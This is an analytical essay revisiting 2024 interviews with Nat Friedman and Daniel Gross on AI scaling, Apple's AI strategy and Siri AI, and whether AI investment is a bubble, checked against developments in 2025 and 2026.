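Video was one possible remedy for a shortage of data. In an exchange excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Nat Friedman discusses Sora, and image wisdom*, Friedman said the creators of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, saw it as a simulator of the world, still at an early scale. He had also asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for his "most unhinged research idea", and Karpathy suggested training a model on pictures of web pages and having it answer with a picture of a page. Friedman estimated that YouTube held about an exabyte of data, orders of magnitude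 more than the text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of video because consecutive frames are often nearly identical. More video might not help much anyway if models were simply learning less from additional data.

Friedman said training runs can fail because computing clusters are hard to keep running or because developers choose a bad architecture. He estimated that new large pre-training runs came only about every three years, so the industry would be slow to recover from a failure. He speculated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, might have come from a failed run of GPT-5. Independent mistakes are unlikely to stop the whole field, though. If three companies each had a one-in-four chance of failing with their next model, all three would fail only about 1.6% of the time. A shared cause, such as late chip deliveries, would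 make a general slowdown more likely.

Trouble inside a leading company could also delay progress. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The guests' immediate reaction isn't public, but Friedman discussed the consequences the following June. By then Microsoft had hired the leaders of Inflection, another AI company. Friedman agreed with Thompson that this was "clearly" a hedge against OpenAI, and thought Microsoft also wanted new product leaders. He spoke of the "fragility" of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI but expected it to continue because each company needed the other.

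Regulation did not come up as a limit in that conversation. The closest remark was Gross's, at Stripe in 2026, that AI adoption had "started getting rate limited on safety in the enterprise". He meant fear among people who run large businesses, which could slow the use of AI without slowing research.

### GPT-5 as a test

In June 2024 Gross thought GPT-5 might be "only a modest miracle", and Friedman worried that it might feel like a mere "GPT-4.5". OpenAI released a model called GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August.

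Many users were disappointed with GPT-5, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These complaints are weak evidence about scaling, because some users missed the older model's personality and a fault at launch sent some requests to the wrong version of GPT-5.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still worked. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* says GPT-5 used less computing power than GPT-4.5 despite being more capable. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so this depends on outside estimates. If they are right, OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less computing power, and GPT-5's results don't show what a much larger run would have achieved.

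GPT-4.5 is a closer match to the test Friedman had in mind. OpenAI called it its largest model at the time, yet in the company's own comparisons on mathematics and science it scored below o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. This suggests that extra pre-training had become a less efficient way to improve those skills. It doesn't show that GPT-4.5 departed from Friedman's straight line, which plots prediction error. A model can stay on that line and still score below a reasoning model on mathematics.

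Models have kept improving through 2026, so the general slowdown that Friedman considered possible has not happened. In April he told Stripe's audience that a new model quickly dazzles people, but they get used to it and decide after a couple of quiet months that AI is dead, until the next big improvement. He was a Meta executive by then, but he fairly described how some people reacted to GPT-5. The continued improvement in models doesn't show whether returns to pre-training have fallen, because some of it comes from post-training and from letting models reason for longer.

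### Human researchers as the bottleneck

In April 2026 Friedman told Stripe's audience that the people who develop the models also limit progress. They have to make decisions, run experiments, attend meetings and sleep, and "all those things slow it down", he said. He said the main project at every AI lab was to take people out of this process, and he expected progress to accelerate as the labs succeeded.

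But in June 2024 he had told Stratechery that researchers had many more ideas than computing power to test them. If that remains true, any extra ideas from AI systems will also have to wait for chips, unless the systems also get better at choosing which experiments to run.

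## June 2024: Apple's position and the question of a bubble

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, on 10 June 2024. In the seventh interview, published three days later, Thompson joked that Apple was the new "obvious winner" from AI, after Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and then Google again. His guests thought Apple was in a strong position. They also discussed whether AI investment had become a bubble. The two subjects are related because if several companies sell similar models at falling prices, Apple can buy a good one cheaply, but the companies that developed the models may never recover their costs.

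### The case for Apple

Friedman counted three to five companies competing to make the best model, with none clearly ahead. Most of them planned to sell access through APIs, and he expected prices to keep falling by 90% a year. Apple could buy from whichever company it preferred while it improved its own models. Friedman said Apple would be in a harder position if OpenAI's models were even twice as good as everyone else's.

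Gross added that Apple had an advantage in chips. Apple and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, and he thought only Apple could reserve more of TSMC's capacity than Nvidia. He also thought Apple had gained from waiting, because it could watch other companies make mistakes in public.

Apple's other advantage was its customer base. Thompson said Apple would be shipping its AI to a billion people, but most of them would first need a new phone. When he spoke, only the iPhone 15 Pro models could run Apple Intelligence. Thompson took this as a sign that Apple had started late. He thought that with more warning it would have put 8 gigabytes of memory in the cheaper iPhone 15 too. Memory matters because a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Even at 4 bits it takes up 1.5 gigabytes, and the phone needs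 memory for everything else it runs.

### One request through Apple's design

Friedman described the small local model at the center of Apple's design as a "little router". It interprets each request and selects what should handle it. It can answer the request itself, call a function in one of the phone's apps, or send the request to a larger model on Apple's servers or, if the user agrees, to ChatGPT. Thompson thought this local agent would "control all the value", because it would choose which model handled each request.

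In Apple's demonstration, a woman asked when her mother's flight would land and where they were going to dinner. Thompson called it one of the best technology demonstrations in years, because everybody could see how annoying it is to find that information. The table shows how the design could handle her questions. The last request was not in the demonstration. The last column is illustrative, since the router makes the choice.

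| Request | What the system has to do | Where it could do the work |
|---|---|---|
| When does my mother's flight land? | Identify her mother, find the flight in an email or message, look up its current status | Local model and apps, plus a live flight-data service |
| Where are we having dinner? | Find the plan in a message thread and pick out the restaurant | Local model, or Apple's servers if the task is too hard for the phone |
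| How long does it take to get there? | Work out that "there" means the restaurant, then get a route | Local model and a maps app |
| Can you write a poem for her birthday? | Write new text | ChatGPT, with the woman's permission |

For the first three requests, access to the woman's messages and apps matters more than how capable the model is. Apple could therefore offer something useful with a weaker model than OpenAI's. Friedman pointed out that the design was also a hedge. The router could keep more requests on the phone if local models improved quickly, or send more to servers if they didn't. Gross imagined that a phone and a server might share one answer, with the phone writing out a math problem and the server taking over after the equals sign.

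Apple left most open-ended writing to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's brand would suffer if the result was offensive or wrong. Gross doubted that OpenAI gained much from the arrangement. He thought a consumer company should aim for the top of the value chain, and he didn't think OpenAI was doing that by supplying answers inside another company's assistant.

### Friedman's doubt about reliable action

Friedman worried that he and the others had been too effusive, so he offered "one bear statement". He said models had succeeded mostly at generating text and images, while Apple needed them to take actions by calling functions in apps. Some demonstrations had worked, but nobody had done this as reliably as Apple needed, or for so many people.

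Mistakes accumulate when a request has several steps. Suppose the flight question requires four steps, each of which independently succeeds 95% of the time. The whole request then succeeds only 81% of the time, or 96% if each step succeeds 99% of the time. Copilot's users could ignore a bad line of gray text, but somebody who asks for an arrival time can't easily tell that the answer is wrong.

Friedman considered execution Apple's biggest risk. Thompson agreed that reliable action would be a real innovation for Apple, while the rest of what it had announced was "fast following".

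### What Apple shipped, delayed and bought

Apple released the simpler features first, starting in late 2024. Thompson and Friedman had praised its AI summaries of notifications and email, but in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps after they misstated headlines. Two months later it indefinitely postponed the personalized Siri, which was supposed to handle requests like the one about the flight. In Stratechery's *Apple and Its Intelligence Gaps*, Thompson responded that Apple should get over itself and let outside developers build AI software on its hardware, which he still considered excellent.

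Apple instead looked for a better model. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), Thompson wrote that Apple had tried to build its own models, failed to ship them, and licensed Google's Gemini. He quoted the analyst Horace Dediu, who put the price at about $1 billion a year. Dediu thought the deal might be brilliant because Apple could switch suppliers whenever a better model appeared, which is almost exactly the option Friedman had described.

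In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, which Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) calls an entirely new version of Siri. Thompson reviewed the presentation in Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand*. Apple took great care to show real demonstrations this time, and they worked. In one, Mike Rockwell, the new head of Siri, had Siri AI set a reminder to enter a lottery for concert tickets. Thompson noted that a state-of-the-art agent would have entered the lottery for him. Siri AI relies partly on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers, so Apple ended up renting computing power as well as licensing a model.

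AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) dates the public release to 14 September, 27 months after the demonstration of the mother's flight. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) notes that Apple still labeled Siri AI a beta. Customers in the European Union didn't get it on iPhones or iPads at launch. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), which gives only the company's side of the dispute, attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and says regulators rejected all of Apple's proposals for supporting rival assistants safely.

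Reviewers disagreed about how good the new Siri was. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was delighted after using a test version for a month. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it practical but plain. In the most informative review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) thought Apple's models were far behind the leading ones and couldn't see Siri replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. But he also called Siri a breath of fresh air because it is built into the device, knows about the user and can act in the user's apps.

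Friedman was therefore right about the main risk and about Apple's ability to buy its way out of trouble. The case for Apple's customer base has also held up, though mainly because customers waited. Thompson concluded in June 2026 that Siri only had to be good enough, since most consumers don't want an agent that makes them more productive.

### How far local models and cheap models could go

Gross went further than Friedman on local models. He said he had never understood why they couldn't become really good. By his rough figures, a resting person uses about 100 watts, a MacBook 80 and an iPhone 10, so he thought something close to human ability might be possible on a personal device. He also thought most of what people do is simple, and that AI developers' efforts to cut their own costs would produce models small enough for consumers to run. He still expected difficult work, such as chemistry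 or perhaps a tax return, to stay in the cloud.

The energy comparison suggests that physics doesn't rule out a very capable local model. It gives little indication of whether engineers can build one soon, and memory has turned out to be a serious obstacle. Thompson had once argued for local models, but by March 2026 he thought reasoning models had weakened the case for them. Reasoning models generate many more tokens and need to keep much more text in context.

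A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, these results take up about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a context of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 gigabytes in addition to the model's weights. Thompson saw no prospect of local reasoning models competing with cloud models in the foreseeable future.

Apple has nevertheless put a larger model on its phones than Friedman expected. It has 20 billion parameters, which would take up 10 gigabytes at four bits each. The model is divided into many smaller parts, called experts. Models of this type usually select experts for each token, so all the experts have to be in memory. Apple's model selects them once per query, so the phone only has to load the ones that query uses. This supports Gross's view of everyday tasks, but Apple still needs servers for other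 tasks.

Friedman's forecast about pricing power looks weaker. In March 2026 Thompson argued that agents depend on close integration between a model and its harness, the software that directs the model, gives it tools and checks its work. If so, customers can't easily swap one model for another, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can earn higher profits. His main example was Microsoft, which had wanted to treat models as interchangeable but built Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, on Anthropic's technology. Microsoft sold the agent in a bundle for $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top plan.

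Friedman could still be right about the price of a given level of ability. A model that matches last year's best may cost a tenth as much, while customers pay a premium for this year's best. That would suit Apple, which sells to people with modest needs, better than it would suit Microsoft.

### Friedman's Webvan argument

Thompson raised the question of a bubble by citing Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had told investors that the first company to reach the next level of AI gets to announce a breakthrough, while the second announces something 0.3% better. Thompson concluded that whether there was a bubble hardly mattered, because companies would make the same investments either way. People he met at a trade show in Taiwan had told him it was probably a bubble but they had no choice.

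Friedman had no doubt that AI was in a bubble, and pointed to the size of the funding rounds and the amount of capital involved. He thought bubbles were bad for investors but great for consumers, because many companies try different things at once and even the failures leave something useful behind.

His example was Webvan, an online grocery startup from the dot-com era. Customers and workers didn't yet have smartphones, so Webvan couldn't send people to pick up orders from ordinary shops. It built its own warehouses and tried to automate them, but too few people bought groceries online, and the company spent a great deal of money before it failed. Some of the people who had worked on the warehouses later founded Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots. Amazon bought Kiva and built tens of thousands of its robots, and some former Webvan executives ended up running Amazon's grocery delivery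 business.

The Webvan story shows that knowledge can outlast a bankrupt company, but not that the benefits were worth the money or that the robots would not have been developed without Webvan. Friedman also chose a failure with an unusually successful legacy. He said people should thank venture capitalists for "philanthropically funding" this kind of progress, and Gross replied that they didn't see themselves as philanthropists.

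### Gross and Thompson on a downturn

Gross agreed that it was logical to believe in a bubble, that many people would lose money and that historic companies would emerge. But he thought the comparison with the dot-com crash had a weakness. In the 1990s, telecom companies built networks before there were enough internet users to fill them, and no one could do much to bring people online faster. By 2024 almost everyone was online, and he saw clear demand for what he called a "factory for intelligence". He thought the greater risk was that developers might fail to make models good enough.

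As a pessimistic case, Gross compared AI to self-driving cars. People in San Francisco in 2011 expected them much sooner than they arrived, but Waymo eventually got them onto the city's streets. He thought AI could similarly disappoint for years without a market crash like the one in 2000. If the price of Nvidia's chips fell by half, he expected companies with cash to buy them and keep going.

Thompson thought his guests were underestimating how bad a downturn could be, because markets overcorrect after a bubble. He remembered 2001 and 2002 as a bleak time in technology. Great companies emerged from it, but partly because engineers were out of work and cheap to hire. Companies such as Google could also buy "dark fiber", the unused cables that telecom companies had laid. Thompson doubted that old GPUs would be as valuable, because they wear out and newer chips use far less energy for the same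 work.

Friedman expected only a "small winter". Meta could use spare chips to rank videos and choose advertisements, and researchers could use them for experiments. He and Thompson agreed that the largest companies could lose billions of dollars and survive. There has been no such downturn since, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

### $75 billion of spending and a few billion of revenue

Thompson suggested a simpler way for the boom to end. Companies' capital expenditure on AI was about $75 billion, for a few billion dollars of revenue, and the rest of the revenue might never come. Friedman accepted this as a real possibility. He asked why a company would spend $100 billion on a cluster if its AI products couldn't bring in more than $5 or $6 billion. He thought the big companies had already committed to spending in 2025, but that 2026 was uncertain.

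The two figures aren't directly comparable, because capital expenditure pays for equipment that lasts several years. If all $75 billion went on equipment with a five-year life, the cost would be $15 billion a year before electricity, staff and interest, which is still several times the revenue Thompson mentioned. This estimate depends heavily on the equipment's lifespan. Thompson later wrote that most hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, assume their chips last five years, and that even this may be too long.

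AI companies did go on to earn large revenues. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion of annualized revenue by July 2026. Expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, which summarizes research by the analysis firm Exponential View, puts revenue for the whole generative AI industry at $110 billion in 2025 and forecasts $175 billion for 2026.

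Falling prices have apparently not prevented this growth. The same summary says that each 10% fall in the price of tokens increases usage by 12–18%. Total spending would then rise by about 1–6%.

But spending on equipment has grown too. In a panel discussion published by the Milken Institute (2026), the consultant Matthieu Courtecuisse put AI capital expenditure at around $1 trillion for the year and said the industry needed $5 trillion of revenue to justify it. If "a few billion" meant $5 billion in 2024, capital expenditure was then 15 times revenue. With capital expenditure of $1 trillion and revenue of $175 billion, it is now less than six times revenue. The ratio has improved, but the gap in dollars has grown from $70 billion to about $825 billion. These are rough figures from different people, and they leave out revenue from older businesses, such as advertising, that use some of the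 equipment.

Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period extended over a full year at the same pace, so $100 billion means about $8.3 billion a month. It doesn't show how much it costs to serve the customers, or whether they will keep paying. Todd's figure is good evidence for Gross's belief in demand, and it refutes the fear that AI products couldn't earn more than a few billion dollars, but it can't show that a trillion dollars of new equipment will pay for itself.

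### The Bank of England's warning

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was making the financial system more vulnerable. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected AI-related bond issues by the hyperscalers to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reported that the Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

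Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reported a larger figure of more than $4 trillion for the hyperscalers' total exposure. This counts their existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not an estimate of losses.

The Bank was mainly concerned with how any trouble would spread. A company can borrow to make a sound investment, and investors can overpay for shares without any borrowing. A bubble exists if prices are too high for the profits that eventually follow, and nobody knows those profits yet. Rapid growth doesn't rule out a bubble, since internet use was growing quickly when telecom companies overbuilt their networks.

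The warning matters more for the disagreement about how deep a downturn would be. In 2024 Thompson and Friedman assumed that the biggest companies could pay for their own mistakes. Once those companies borrow hundreds of billions of dollars, lenders take on some of the risk, which makes Thompson's gloomier view more plausible.

### Thompson's changing view of bubbles

Thompson has given a different answer almost every time he has discussed whether AI is a bubble. In June 2024, he was undecided. In November 2025, he wrote in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* that "this is a bubble", pointing out that OpenAI had agreed to $1.4 trillion in deals despite reported revenue of only $13 billion. By March 2026, he no longer thought it was a bubble.

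Thompson's 2025 essay resembles Friedman's Webvan argument, but the resemblance isn't good evidence that Friedman influenced him. Thompson doesn't mention Friedman or Gross, and he credits the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that speculation pays for infrastructure that later generations use cheaply, and Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who argued that bubbles get many people to innovate at the same time.

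Thompson changed his mind in 2026 because of agents. A chatbot answers a question once, while an agent may call a reasoning model many times, use other software and check the results. One person can also run several agents, so demand for computing power can rise sharply without many new users. Thompson argued that the hyperscalers were responding to customers they already couldn't serve. This agrees with what Gross had said about demand, but again Thompson doesn't credit him. He mentions the interview series only when describing how few AI products there were in 2022.

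A shortage today is weaker evidence against a bubble than Thompson suggests. In January 2026, he told John Collison that the severe shortage of memory chips at the time would lead to too much capacity in a few years. The three big memory manufacturers all respond to high prices by building factories. AI data centers could go through a similar cycle.

### From a glut of chip factories to a shortage

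In the June 2024 interview, Thompson suggested that chip factories, or fabs, might become the dark fiber of AI. Neither guest had proposed this, and he said it occurred to him during the conversation. He predicted a "massive glut" of advanced manufacturing, because Intel was rushing to build fabs and TSMC would have to respond. If the AI boom then collapsed, the fabs would remain and could produce chips very cheaply, which would benefit customers but hurt TSMC's shareholders. In the 2025 essay he again named fabs as a lasting benefit of the boom, along with power generation.

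TSMC did not respond as he had predicted, and its capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), Thompson blamed this caution for the shortage of AI chips and called TSMC a brake on the whole industry. The company had raised spending by 37% to $41 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. But a new fab takes two to three years to build, so most of the extra chips would not arrive until 2028 or 2029.

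Thompson considered TSMC's caution rational. Nearly all of a fab's costs come from building and equipping it, and TSMC has to pay them whether or not customers order chips. If it builds too little, though, the hyperscalers lose sales. Thompson wanted these companies to help Intel and Samsung become serious competitors, so that TSMC would risk losing business by waiting. Collison asked why they couldn't pay TSMC in advance for more fabs. Thompson answered that this might work but would leave them dependent on a monopolist, with costs that kept growing.

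Thompson had good evidence for the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* says that TSMC's N3 process, which makes some of its most advanced chips, is one of the tightest constraints on AI data centers, and that the hyperscalers would have spent even more if they could have bought enough chips. Thompson may have become slightly more optimistic in April, when TSMC was adding N3 fabs. Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), a set of notes on his newsletter, describes his April Update as a revision of his January argument.

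C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, was less confident about demand than Thompson. He said in January that he was "very nervous" about the planned spending and had spent months checking with his customers and their customers that the demand was real. If demand weakens before the new fabs open, the glut that Thompson predicted in 2024 could still happen.
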